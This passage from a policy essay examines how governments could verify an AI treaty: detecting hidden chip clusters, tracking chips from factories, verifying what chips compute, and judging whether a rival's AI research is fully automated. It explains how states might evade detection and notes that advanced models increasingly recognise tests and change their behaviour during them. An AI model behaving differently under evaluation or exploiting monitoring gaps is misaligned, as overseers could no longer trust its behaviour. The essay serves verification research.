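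MIRI's limit would also require a different kind of sacrifice than START did. After START, each side could still deploy thousands of warheads, so neither had to give up its nuclear deterrent. Under MIRI's limit, a leading AI company could sell access to its old models but would have little reason to train new general-purpose ones. The new models would have to stay under 10^24 FLOP, less than its best existing models had used, and the company couldn't use new methods to make up the difference. Its investors would lose the growth they had invested in, and would probably fight harder than the shipyards did.

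START also took nine years of intermittent negotiation. If talks on AI took as long and methods kept becoming three times as efficient each year, 10^24 FLOP would by the end achieve what took about 2 × 10^28 at the start, or 20 times Aguirre's cap. Negotiators would have to keep revising the proposed limit, or agree to stop research on better methods before they had agreed on anything else.

Scher and colleagues suggest a way to start sooner in an appendix to their draft, which describes a hypothetical series of stages in which the ban comes late. The United States and China would first make joint declarations and begin sharing information. They would then set up secure channels between senior officials and notify each other before training runs above an agreed size. The incident channel that the two governments agreed to set up in September 2026 is a modest version of one of these steps.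 Unlike a threshold for a ban, a notification threshold could start at the level of the largest current models, and governments could lower it once they had some practice checking each other's reports.

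## Could a government detect a forbidden training run or a hidden chip cluster?

Exchanging reports would help two governments that both mean to comply, but a government that means to cheat will omit its secret cluster from its report. How easily others could find that cluster depends mostly on its size. They could probably find a cluster of 10,000 H100s if its owner hadn't tried to hide it. They might well miss one of 1,000, and one of 100 could run unnoticed for months in an ordinary building. Finding a cluster would reveal only its location, because no one can tell from satellite images whether the chips are being used for a forbidden training run or a busy chatbot.

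Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide detection into three tasks, much as Scher and colleagues do: finding chips that already exist, tracking new ones as they leave the factory, and making sure that chips in known buildings are not used for anything forbidden. They argue that as clusters shrink, finding hidden chips is the first task to fail.

### Finding a cluster from outside

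Scher and colleagues think a cluster of 100,000 chips would be easy to find, and one of 10,000 probably would be too. They are uncertain about 1,000 chips and think anything below 100 would likely be quite difficult to find. They report no test of these estimates. Koopmanschap and Barten come closer to a test by working out what a cluster of each size would look like from outside.

Chips turn almost all their electricity into heat, so the best clue is the cooling equipment. A cluster of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. The chips would fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings smaller than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so one on a building that small would be unusual. A cluster of 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of air-cooled chillers as a hospital or a supermarket.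 A hundred H100s would fit in a 12-meter container, with air-conditioning units like those on 43 percent of American commercial buildings.

Koopmanschap and Barten base the 10 MW cutoff on a classifier that Joshua Clymer built to recognize data centers. It identified every site above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four below it. Four sites are weak evidence for a general rule, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the cutoff rests on this one analysis of public data. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller clusters.

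Electricity use points to a similar cutoff. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide. Inspectors could probably cover that many, since the International Atomic Energy Agency already monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities. But by the same estimate, 10,000 to 30,000 data centers exceed 0.1 MW, which is enough to power 100 H100s. Millions of ordinary businesses draw about that much. MIRI's draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country, so visiting 1,000 suspicious buildings there would take at least 50 years.

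According to Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW. A cluster that size would be hard to hide on a public grid. But they note that the reactors on some aircraft carriers generate a comparable amount, so a determined state might supply its own power.

### What outsiders have already found

Epoch AI's work tracking data centers with public information is close to a field trial of detection. In late 2025, its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* covered 13 large American sites with about 15 percent of the world's AI computing power. By September 2026 it covered 86 sites with 44 percent, according to its *AI data centers*, and its *Methodology* puts the share at 46 percent on December 3. Koopmanschap and Barten use the 15 percent figure, so they understate what a small team can do with public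 information.

The researchers look for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation in satellite images, then estimate how much power the site uses. At a Google data center in Omaha, they counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly the capacity listed in a permit. Such estimates can also be badly wrong. When the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, their model gave 1.5 GW, which was impossible for a building of that size.

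Secret projects would probably be harder to find, because Epoch AI usually learns of a site from news reports, company announcements or other databases before it studies the images. It first heard of Amazon's data centers in Mississippi from the *New York Times*, then searched Madison County for buildings resembling one it knew in Indiana. Some known sites also lack obvious outdoor cooling fans, the most useful clue. Amazon's standard data center has none, yet it can hold tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips.

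The 46 percent has a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. Most of the rest is probably missing because Epoch AI mostly leaves out data centers that opened before 2024 and often misses those below 100 MW, not because it is hidden. Coverage is weakest in China, where an American inspector would most want it. Only three of the 86 sites were there. According to Globaïa's *The Build-out*, which maps the data, that number reflects what open sources can verify, not where companies are building.

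Epoch AI also often can't tell who is using a data center or for what. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* therefore recommends using satellite images alongside other methods.

### If the owner is hiding it

All of these estimates assume nobody is trying to deceive the observer. If someone were deliberately hiding chips, Koopmanschap and Barten say, no one could rule out a cluster of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though hiding 100,000 would be difficult. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, judge that a cheat would be less likely to use the seabed than an underground or disguised site on land, but they don't rule out the seabed.

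Sales records give a rough upper limit on how many chips anyone could be hiding. Of the 20.2 million AI chips in Epoch AI's data, researchers have traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would trace much of the remainder and leave about a million unaccounted for. That is still too many to be reassuring, because the data center with the most computing power that Epoch AI knows of, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s.

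Smuggling accounts for some of the gap. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. The wide range reflects how little is known about the trade, but even the low figure would fill ten clusters of 10,000 chips. Smuggled chips aren't necessarily in secret clusters, though. A Chinese company may have bought them to run an ordinary cloud service, and hidden the purchase from American export officials but not from Beijing. If China joined a treaty and enforced it, its police could find many of these chips. But if China meant to cheat, the smuggled chips would be convenient to use because no manufacturer's records would show where they went.

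People may be a better source than images. Building and running a large data center takes electricians, cooling technicians, hardware suppliers and researchers, any of whom might talk. Scher and Thiergart think governments could have interviews, informants and similar methods working in less than a year. Nuclear inspectors got this kind of help when member states gave the International Atomic Energy Agency intelligence about Iran's undeclared enrichment and North Korea's undeclared plutonium. These cases show that secret state projects can leak, but not how often, because nobody can count the projects that were never discovered.

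Scher and colleagues doubt that any government has a large secret AI data center today, but they think this could change as governments realize how superintelligence would affect their power. A treaty would therefore be easier to verify if states began counting chips before anyone had a strong reason to hide them.

### Is there time to inspect?

Inspectors also have to find a cluster before it finishes a forbidden training run. The table lists the running times from MIRI's draft alongside the evidence on detection. The running times assume 8-bit arithmetic and chips that are busy half the time. The last column assumes that the cluster runs for a year.

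| H100s | MIRI's estimate | Appearance from outside | Time to 10^24 FLOP | FLOP in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easy to find | Very large cooling plant, about 130 MW | 2.8 hours | 3 × 10^27 |
| 10,000 | Probably easy | Cooling towers or large chillers, about 10 MW | 1.2 days | 3 × 10^26 |
| 1,000 | Unclear | Chillers like a hospital's, about 1 MW | 11.7 days | 3 × 10^25 |
| 100 | Quite difficult below this size | Ordinary air conditioning, about 0.1 MW | 117 days | 3 × 10^24 |

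Larger clusters are easier to find, but they reach the limit of 10^24 FLOP sooner. A hidden cluster of 10,000 chips would reach it in about 28 hours. If the Executive Council called for a challenge inspection the moment training began, and the country took the full 24 hours it is allowed to open the site, inspectors could arrive four hours before the cluster reached the limit. With 1,000 chips, they would have more than ten days, so the accused government could first take its five days to explain itself. With 100 chips, they would have almost four months but probably wouldn't know which building to visit.

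Building a data center gives other governments much more warning than the training run does. Large data centers take months or years to build, and satellite images show the cleared land, roofs and cooling equipment as they appear. Other governments could therefore learn of a purpose-built site for 10,000 chips well before anyone switched it on. They would get less warning if the owner converted an existing building.

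The first months of a treaty would be especially risky. MIRI's schedule allows ten days to bring clusters of 1,000 to 10,000 chips under monitoring. In that time, a hidden cluster of 5,000 chips could complete four training runs of 10^24 FLOP each.

One such run might not be a disaster, if MIRI's bet on where to set the limit is right. The drafters would worry more about a cluster that stayed hidden, because 1,000 H100s could perform 30 times the permitted amount of computation in a year. MIRI acknowledges that covert clusters would remain a problem whatever the thresholds were.

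### Following new chips from the factory

Governments could track new chips more easily, because few companies can make them. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures about 90 percent of the most advanced processors. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print them, and three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) supply the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a coalition controlling these companies could track every new AI chip, or halt production if it couldn't.

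Sales records are already a good start for tracking chips. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, so the records of five companies would cover most of it. But to be sure that nobody diverted a shipment, inspectors would need access to the factories, the packaging and testing plants, and the buildings where owners install the chips.

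Scher and colleagues compare monitoring chip factories with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987. That treaty let inspectors stand outside former missile plants for 13 years, weighing large vehicles as they left and sometimes X-raying them. Chip inspectors would have to work inside the factory, because chips are small enough to carry out in a suitcase and inspectors couldn't tell a chip's purpose from its weight. They could recognize today's AI chips by their large memory and their circuits for multiplying matrices.

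Chips that reliably report their own location would reduce the need for inspectors, but nobody has made one that could withstand a hostile government. Manufacturers could add location tracking to some existing chips with a software update. Owners could refuse the update, and Scher and colleagues expect that a state could defeat the tracking anyway. They recommend it mainly against private smugglers.

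China is developing its own supply chain for AI chips, and tracking those chips would require Beijing's cooperation. But Koopmanschap and Barten think advanced chip factories are too large and complex to build secretly, and that this will probably remain true for several years.

If tracking worked, governments would need to search for hidden chips only once, when the treaty began, because no more could be hidden after that. The hidden stock would also shrink as chips broke. Scher and colleagues say AI chips typically have a life cycle of only a few years. But owners often retire chips because better ones have come out. MIRI's draft would ban work on better chips, so a cheating state might keep its old ones longer than companies do now.

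### What are the chips computing?

Even when inspectors know where the chips are, they still have to find out what the chips are doing without stealing the owner's models or military secrets. The most detailed plan is in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that draws on earlier research and 18 expert interviews. The paper proposes six largely independent layers of verification, so that a cheat who got past one might still be caught by the next.

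| Layer | How it would work | State of readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep a protected record of their own activity | Some features are common, but nobody can yet rely on them against a state |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted copy the data passing between chips | Could fit existing chips; the analysis remains unsolved |
| Analog sensors | Meters show how much work the chips did, and trusted computers repeat samples of it | Needs new sensors, tamper-proof enclosures and trusted computers |
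| Whistleblower programs | Staff report violations | Ready to start |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies in what staff tell them | Simple and has precedents |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, hacking and intercepted signals | Already in use |

The last three layers need no new technology, but they work only if someone talks or makes a mistake. Installing network taps and sensors and protecting them from tampering requires on-site access. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around all three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. They found a plausible way to address every problem they identified, but much of that technology doesn't exist yet and no one has tried to break it.

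In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack and colleagues (2025) think that verifying compliance with rules for data centers could be possible within a few years if governments made a serious effort. One of their schemes requires special-purpose devices in the monitored data centers and another data center, trusted by both sides, to analyze the results confidentially. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that security features in the chips themselves would take two to five years. More than a year after that estimate appeared, they knew of no significant progress and thought the work would still take two to five years.

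More recent designs try to avoid trusting the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) describes a gateway through which all of a cluster's traffic would pass. Passive splitters in the optical fiber would copy the signals for later checking, while the gateway would remove messages hidden in the traffic's timing or formatting. An owner could still run a secret job inside the cluster but would have great trouble getting the results out. The designers think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months, but the design's security will remain unproven until someone builds one and attacks it.

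Until these devices are ready, inspectors could use cruder methods. They could slow the connections between chips to hamper training, as MIRI's draft allows. They could also put cameras and staff in the building. The International Atomic Energy Agency already monitors nuclear sites this way, with more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. If inspectors still weren't sure, they could have the chips switched off. Koopmanschap and Barten consider the monitoring of known sites a solvable problem, largely because inspectors would have the option of a shutdown.

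Small errors in analog sensor readings matter at large sites. Suppose inspectors use a power meter to estimate how much computation a cluster of 10,000 H100s performed, and the owner's declared jobs account for only 90 percent of it. The missing tenth equals the output of 1,000 chips, which could reach the limit of 10^24 FLOP in 12 days. At Colossus 2, a 1 percent discrepancy would equal the output of about 11,000 H100s, which could reach the limit in just over a day. Epoch AI finds that the record for power at a single data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, so the same percentage error represents a growing amount of computation.

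Baker and colleagues designed their system for larger violations, in which thousands of chips are used for several months. Even 2,000 H100s running for two months could perform 10^25 FLOP, ten times MIRI's limit. The system would therefore suit a treaty with limits like Aguirre's better than one with limits like MIRI's.

Verification may not have to be perfect to deter cheating. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* uses a model from cryptography in which a cheat wants above all to avoid getting caught. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty exceeds the expected gain. If the chance is one in ten, the penalty has to be more than ten times the gain. A penalty that large is realistic for a company that wants a slightly better chatbot, but there may be none large enough for a government that expects superintelligence to give it permanent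 dominance, so the chance of detection would have to be very high.

### How better methods wear down a limit

Even inspectors who could enforce a limit of 10^24 FLOP perfectly would be enforcing a weaker limit each year. If the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of r each year, the time it takes to fall tenfold is:

t = log 10 / log r

At the threefold annual rate that MIRI cites, the compute needed to train a given model falls tenfold in about 2.1 years. A model that needs 10^24 FLOP when the treaty is signed would need 10^23 after 2.1 years and 10^22, the reporting threshold, after 4.2 years. At the Multi-Sovereign strategy's tenfold annual rate, each tenfold drop would take one year.

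The treaty's Technical Body could respond by lowering the limit, but that wouldn't help anyone find the smaller clusters that had become dangerous. If an ability takes 10^26 FLOP to train today, a state that wanted it within four months would need about 10,000 H100s, which others have a fair chance of finding. After a tenfold improvement in training methods, it would need 1,000, with cooling like a hospital's. After another, it would need 100, which would fit in a container. The project would go from probably visible to almost invisible in a little over four years if methods improved threefold a year, or in two years if they improved tenfold a year.

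Better chips would also make detection harder because they do more work with the same electricity, and outside observers mostly detect electricity and heat. Scher and Thiergart's figure works out to 1.3 kilowatts per H100. Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI's Stargate data center in Abilene, Texas, imply about 0.8 kilowatts for the same computing power. A site at the 10 MW cutoff could therefore hold newer equipment equivalent to about 12,000 H100s, but fewer than 8,000 actual H100s.

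MIRI wants its research ban to slow both trends. If the ban held the improvement in methods to 20 percent a year, a tenfold fall would take more than 12 years. But a state with a secret cluster could also have a secret research team, and outsiders would struggle to tell how fast that team was progressing.

### Many sites, and computation that isn't training

Splitting a training run among several sites would make each site harder to detect. Ten clusters of 1,000 H100s have as many chips as one cluster of 10,000, but no cooling towers to reveal them. Developers have usually avoided splitting runs because chips exchange so much data during training, but researchers are finding methods that require less. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that such methods could eventually let people train on consumer hardware, which their study does not cover.

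More sites also mean more staff, more deliveries and more chances for a mistake. If each of ten sites had an independent 20 percent chance of exposure, the chance of investigators finding at least one would be 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89 percent. In practice the chances wouldn't be independent, since one careful agency might hide all the sites equally well. But one discovery could lead inspectors to the other sites if they followed the suppliers, the money or the network traffic. The legal position would then be clear, because MIRI's draft counts chips networked across sites as one cluster.

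Reinforcement learning makes it harder to say what counts as training. A model attempts a task many times, and the developer adjusts its parameters to favor the attempts that succeeded. Producing the attempts is ordinary inference and may take most of the computation. Suppose a treaty limits training runs to 10^24 FLOP, and a developer spends 9 × 10^23 on attempts and 10^23 on adjusting the parameters. The run reaches the limit if both count, but only a tenth of it if the treaty counts just the adjustments. Producing attempts also needs much less communication between chips than conventional training does, so slow connections would hamper it less.

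Scher and colleagues see early signs that AI progress is coming to depend less on large training runs, beginning with OpenAI's o-series models, which use more computation to answer a question. A limit on training doesn't restrict that extra computation. They also say it is much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new AI than that an existing one isn't doing something dangerous. AI companies already monitor their models for customers trying to make biological weapons, but Scher and colleagues don't know how much that monitoring misses, or whether it would become less reliable as the models improved.

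## Could a government tell that a rival's AI research had become fully automated?

Fully automated AI research doesn't require a large training run, so a government that tracked only chips could miss it. The government would have to learn how much of the research humans still do. AI companies have started to measure this in their own laboratories, but even they can't do it precisely.

### What the companies measure

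Anthropic has published the most about how much of its work AI does. Its June 2026 essay, *When AI builds itself*, reports how much code and research its AI, Claude, produces. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes an index the company added in September, which measures how much of its research AI performs. The same month, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", and eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports how much work the company gives its agents.

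| What the company measured | Result | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Code added to Anthropic's codebase | Claude wrote over 80% in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025 | Some lines matter far more than others |
| Anthropic's AI research and development | Claude "leads" 26% in August 2026, up from under 1% in February | No standard method exists |
| Output of Anthropic's research staff | Four times what it would be without AI, by the median estimate of 130 employees in March 2026 | Anthropic thinks the true figure is somewhat lower |
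| Agents on Anthropic's most-used internal platform | About 30,000 at any one time in August 2026 | A headcount doesn't show what they achieve |
| Work OpenAI hands to agents | 3.1 agent workdays for each human workday | Doesn't show how many people they could replace |
| Tasks OpenAI's "intern" can do | Well-defined ones, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days | OpenAI chose the definition and did the measuring |

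Anthropic's index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from level 0, where AI plays no part, to level 5. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 5, AI would find a problem, work out a solution, test it and deploy it with nobody involved. Anthropic says Claude has not reached level 5 in any of the areas measured.

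The MAIM red line is at level 5, so a company could score 100 percent at level 4 without crossing it. The company would cross the line when people stopped supervising, which requires no new buildings or chip orders. Anthropic already has the thousands of AIs in Hendrycks's example, so whether it matches the example depends on whether its research counts as "fully automated".

Anthropic's safety monitoring shows how little of the agents' work people might see. Software checks every action before an agent carries it out. In August it examined more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people look at about 50 of them. Researchers also supervise the agents they work with. But a company could keep a system like this running long after people had stopped directing the research, and still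 truthfully say that people oversee its AIs.

The figures also disagree about speed. Anthropic's staff estimated that AI quadrupled their output, and its typical engineer adds eight times as much code per day as in 2024. But the company's August risk report says it doesn't yet believe that its research is moving twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, helps explain the difference. If AI makes a share p of the work s times faster and leaves the rest alone, the overall speed-up S is:

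S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

If AI does half the work four times as fast, the whole job gets done only 1.6 times as fast. Anthropic has already run into this limit, since its engineers now produce code faster than their colleagues can review it.

The same formula shows why a rival would have trouble choosing a danger level. Suppose AI did its share of the work instantly. If that share were 26 percent, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. At 90 percent it would go 10 times as fast, and at 99 percent, 100 times. Most of the acceleration would therefore come at the very end, when an error of nine percentage points could hide a tenfold difference in speed. (Anthropic's 26 percent may not correspond to a share of working time, so the first figure is only a rough guide.)

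People at Anthropic still choose the problems. In one experiment, people picked the question of how a weak AI could supervise a stronger one and wrote the scoring rules. AI agents then closed 97 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result, while two human researchers closed 23 percent in about a week. In another test, Claude suggested next steps at points in a human researcher's work, and a second AI compared them with what the researcher had done. It preferred Claude's suggestion 64 percent of the time where the researcher had taken a detour, but only about 20 percent of the time where the researcher had made a strong choice. This suggests that good researchers still have better judgment than Claude, though the AI making the comparison was also Claude.

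### Can outsiders check the figures?

Companies now have good reason to publicize automation, because it impresses customers, investors and recruits. If a high automation score could bring a ban or a cyberattack, they would have reason to report a low one. Anthropic compiles its index from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI's work.

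An outside reviewer can make it harder for a company to issue a misleading report, if the company cooperates. On May 8, METR (2026) published a review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. It also wrote an updated review that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic now plans to go further by giving evaluators from several organizations access comparable to its employees'. An evaluator who sat in on meetings would have a fair chance of noticing if people were no longer making the decisions.

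Public tests of AI models are another independent source of evidence, but they aren't yet conclusive. IFP, a think tank in Washington, reports that Anthropic's own testing puts its recent Mythos models on a new, higher trend, but Epoch AI's tests showed no recent speed-up in AI progress as of August 2026. Even a clear speed-up wouldn't prove that AIs were doing the research, because the developer might have bought more chips or found better data. IFP also points out that full automation might only sustain the current rate of progress, so a rival watching for acceleration would miss it.

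Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 metrics, which would work best in combination. Outsiders could feasibly estimate two of them from public sources: the number of researchers a company employs and how it divides its computation among uses. A falling headcount might mean that AIs had taken over the researchers' work or that the company had lost staff to a competitor.

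Other metrics on the list would be better evidence of full automation, but only the company has the data. One is a record of which actions AIs may take without human approval. If they could choose research projects, launch training runs and put the results into use, an inspector would hardly need the other 13 metrics. Chan and colleagues also suggest asking staff how large a part AI played in each major decision. They recognize that companies would consider the answers highly sensitive and that researchers might understate AI's role to protect their reputations. They suggest that governments collect such information confidentially, perhaps as totals for the whole industry. Industry totals would help a regulator follow the general trend but wouldn't reveal which company had fully automated its research.

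American law requires little of this. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act make companies publish safety frameworks that cover models they use internally, but according to IFP, neither law specifically requires disclosures about automated research. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would also require confidential reports to the Department of Commerce on catastrophic risks from internal use. IFP also wants the government's AI testing center to place its own staff inside the companies. All these measures would inform the US government, but they would benefit the Chinese government only if the US agreed to share what it learned and Chinese officials believed it.

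### What could a rival see?

Without an agreement, a foreign government would have to rely on spying. IFP recommends that American agencies spy on Chinese regulators, AI executives, lead researchers, laboratory computer systems and chip companies. An agency that could read a laboratory's internal messages would have much of the data needed for an index like Anthropic's and could do the scoring itself.

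A government that learned how much of a rival's AI research was automated would still have to work out what that meant. Delaney argues that it is far easier to learn what a rival is doing than to predict the effects of an unprecedented technology. Chinese intelligence might correctly report that AIs led 60 percent of an American company's research without knowing whether superintelligence was one year away or ten. China's leaders might also dismiss the report. Delaney observes that influential people in China seem more likely than those in America to doubt that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence.

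Employees are a promising source of information while companies still have many of them. More than 1,300 people at leading AI companies signed the July letter about pacing automated development, so concern is common among the people who know the most about the research. In September an Anthropic employee, Jacob Coxon, resigned and publicly accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". A foreign government could learn from a post like his that an insider is alarmed, but not how much of the research AIs do. A defector could bring documents, but the government would have to consider whether its rival had sent him.

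Inspectors could learn more by interviewing researchers separately. They might ask who chose last month's experiments and when someone last rejected an agent's proposal. Anthropic quoted one employee who hadn't written any code for about five months. If everyone in a laboratory said they had gone that long without choosing an experiment, inspectors would have a strong sign that the research was close to fully automated. Whistleblower laws would help less, because they protect people who go to their own authorities. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill from 2025, would do little for an engineer who wanted to warn China.

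Automation would also leave fewer people who could reveal the research. A laboratory that once employed 500 researchers might need only 20, whom it could choose for their loyalty. But the AI agents would leave more evidence than the people they replaced. Chan and colleagues note that AI systems produce detailed logs, which make their work easier to audit than human work. A spy who stole the logs could reconstruct the steps behind a discovery, which human researchers might never have written down.

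How a company uses its chips might offer a clue, because it may devote a larger share of them to running AIs as those AIs take over research. Power meters might not reveal the change, since serving customers and running research agents are both inference and could draw power in much the same way. From a distance, a rival might notice only that the company's computing capacity was growing much faster than its sales, which would also be true of a company preparing for a new product.

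### MIRI's case for watching researchers

Scher and colleagues think governments could enforce a ban on AI research partly because so few people have the skills to do it. They estimate the number at thousands or tens of thousands. Governments could keep track of a group that size, much as they watch people who know how to build nuclear weapons.

Random interviews are likely to reach someone in a secret project as long as such projects need many people. Suppose 20,000 people have the skills and inspectors interview 5 percent of them each year, chosen at random. If a secret project employs 200 of them, the inspectors are almost certain to interview at least one (1 − 0.95^200, or more than 99.99 percent). Those interviewed might lie, but the project would need all of them to lie convincingly. If automation let ten people run the same project, the chance of interviewing any of them would fall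 to 40 percent.

A ban that relies on counting experts also assumes that expertise can't be copied. Anthropic's 30,000 agents already outnumber the human experts in this example, although they can't yet do everything the experts can. Someone who stole a model able to do AI research could run thousands of copies without recruiting any well-known scientists. People also might not notice if a project stopped publishing its results. OpenAI described GPT-3 in detail in 2020 and Google published important scaling results in 2022, but IFP says that companies now disclose very little about how they develop AI.

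Scher and colleagues could reply that this is why the ban should take effect before AIs can do research alone. But the MIRI draft lets people keep the models they already have, and MIRI judged in August 2025 that the models available then weren't obviously good enough to matter. A year later, OpenAI claimed to have a system that could do several days of a researcher's work at a time. If the claim is right, a treaty signed now would have to deal with models much closer to automating research.

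Watching people might be getting easier. If AIs can write code and run experiments but still need people to choose worthwhile problems, inspectors could concentrate on the few hundred people who are best at choosing them. This would work only until AIs could choose the problems too.

### How much warning would there be?

Hendrycks and Khoja attribute to Abecassis the view that automated research could lead to superintelligence in days to weeks. His essay says, less specifically, that "others find it plausible" that the process could go too quickly for rivals to identify it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja counter the shorter timeline with projections of months to years. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* describes economic models in which automated research compresses many years of progress into months.

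The disagreement is about how fast automated research would go at first and whether each advance would make the next one easier or harder. Suppose that when research becomes fully automated, superintelligence is still five years away at the normal human pace. The table shows how long the AIs would take to reach it. In the second column, their speed doubles each time they complete a year's worth of progress at the human pace. In the last column, it halves, because the remaining problems are harder or experiments have to wait for chips.

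| Initial speed | Speed keeps doubling | Speed stays the same | Speed keeps halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times human pace | 10 weeks | 6 months | 3.1 years |
| 100 times human pace | 1 week | 18 days | 4 months |

A timeline of days to weeks would require research to start at about 100 times the human pace, without progress becoming much harder. By Amdahl's law, a 100-fold speed-up is possible only if no more than 1 percent of the work, including waiting for experiments, stays at its old speed. *Superintelligence Strategy* supposes an overall speed-up of only 10 times. *AI 2027* leaves about two months between its first superhuman coder and superintelligence, even on its fastest plausible schedule. These estimates support Hendrycks and Khoja, but two months would still leave very little time to respond.

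A single discovery could also make research jump ahead. Delaney would find a large jump surprising, given how steady progress has been. Anthropic likewise says that ideas as important as the transformer arrive years apart, with many small improvements in between. But that record comes from human researchers. If AIs did ten years' work in one, they might come up with several such ideas a year.

Suppose superintelligence arrives ten weeks after AI research becomes fully automated. METR's review of Anthropic's February report came out more than two months after the start of February, even though Anthropic was cooperating. A rival that depended on reports like these would learn of the automation at about the time superintelligence arrived. To act in time, it would need spies who could read a laboratory's records almost as soon as they were written, and leaders who had already decided what to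 do. In *AI 2027*, officials take five months to become alarmed.

If a government had six months to act after a rival fully automated its AI research, it could take up to two months to detect the change and two more to debate a response, and still have two left for sabotage. If the sabotage delayed the rival's project by another six months, the government would gain time for talks. With three years to act, it could ask for an explanation, demand inspections and try sanctions before attacking anything.

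If states had only a week to respond, any ordinary process would be too slow. MIRI's draft, for example, gives an accused government five days to explain itself. States would have to prepare an automatic response, and a false alarm could then start a war before anyone had checked whether the alarm was real. Alternatively, states could respond before research is fully automated, as Abecassis recommends.

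Rivals would get some warning before AI research became fully automated. Anthropic's figure for the share of work that Claude leads rose from under 1 percent to 26 percent in about six months, and a rival that considered 50 percent intolerable could start preparing now. But a lower trigger would cover more companies that don't intend to remove people from their research. Slow progress would give a rival more time to act but less reason to, because, as Delaney points out, the leading country may never gain a decisive advantage if automated research advances too slowly.

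### Testing abilities and guessing intentions

A government could respond to what a rival's AI can do, whether or not the rival uses it for research. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in Congress in June 2026, takes this approach. According to IFP, it would require a report on an internal model that has shown, "when unprompted", that it can "materially accelerate or automate" AI research. Anthropic already says AI makes its research significantly faster, which seems to count as material acceleration. But its employees usually tell Claude what to work on, so the company could argue that Claude had not shown this ability unprompted.

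An American regulator could demand a company's best model and test it. A foreign government can usually test only released models, and the best one may still be in internal use. IFP wants companies to disclose how far ahead their internal models are. Until they do, a foreign government can establish only the minimum that a rival's AI can do.

Even that minimum may be hard to measure. On CORE-Bench, a test of whether an AI can reproduce published research, models went from about 20 percent in 2024 to nearly the maximum score fifteen months later, after which the test could no longer measure improvement. Results also depend on the tools a tester gives the model, so a less skilled foreign agency might get a lower score than the developer would. Chan and colleagues note that advanced models increasingly recognize tests and change their behavior during them. A strong score is a warning that automation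 has become possible, but it doesn't show whether the developer is using the model for research or only to answer customers' questions.

Some plans also depend on what a rival intends. MIRI's draft allows protective actions against activities "aimed at" superintelligence, and MAIM is supposed to deter bids for dominance. Companies announce some of their aims. OpenAI, for example, wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028, although it says this system would work under human supervision. Treating such announcements as provocation would discourage companies from making them.

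A rival most needs to know what a country would do with superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja think Russia, for example, would not trust an American promise to use it only for peaceful purposes. Delaney suggests that the United States could write the promise into the rules its AIs follow. These AIs would refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and would block any attempt to build a new AI without the same rule. OpenAI and Anthropic already publish documents describing how their models should behave, so China could read a rule like this. To rely on it, China would have to confirm that the most capable American model actually followed the rule and that no other version existed without it. Delaney doubts that the United States would accept such a restriction anyway.

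A rival country may not have a single intention to discover. Delaney treats the United States as one decision-maker for simplicity, but acknowledges that private companies make many of the important choices about American AI. A spy in the White House could correctly report that the president had no plan to build superintelligence while a company in California was a few months from building it.
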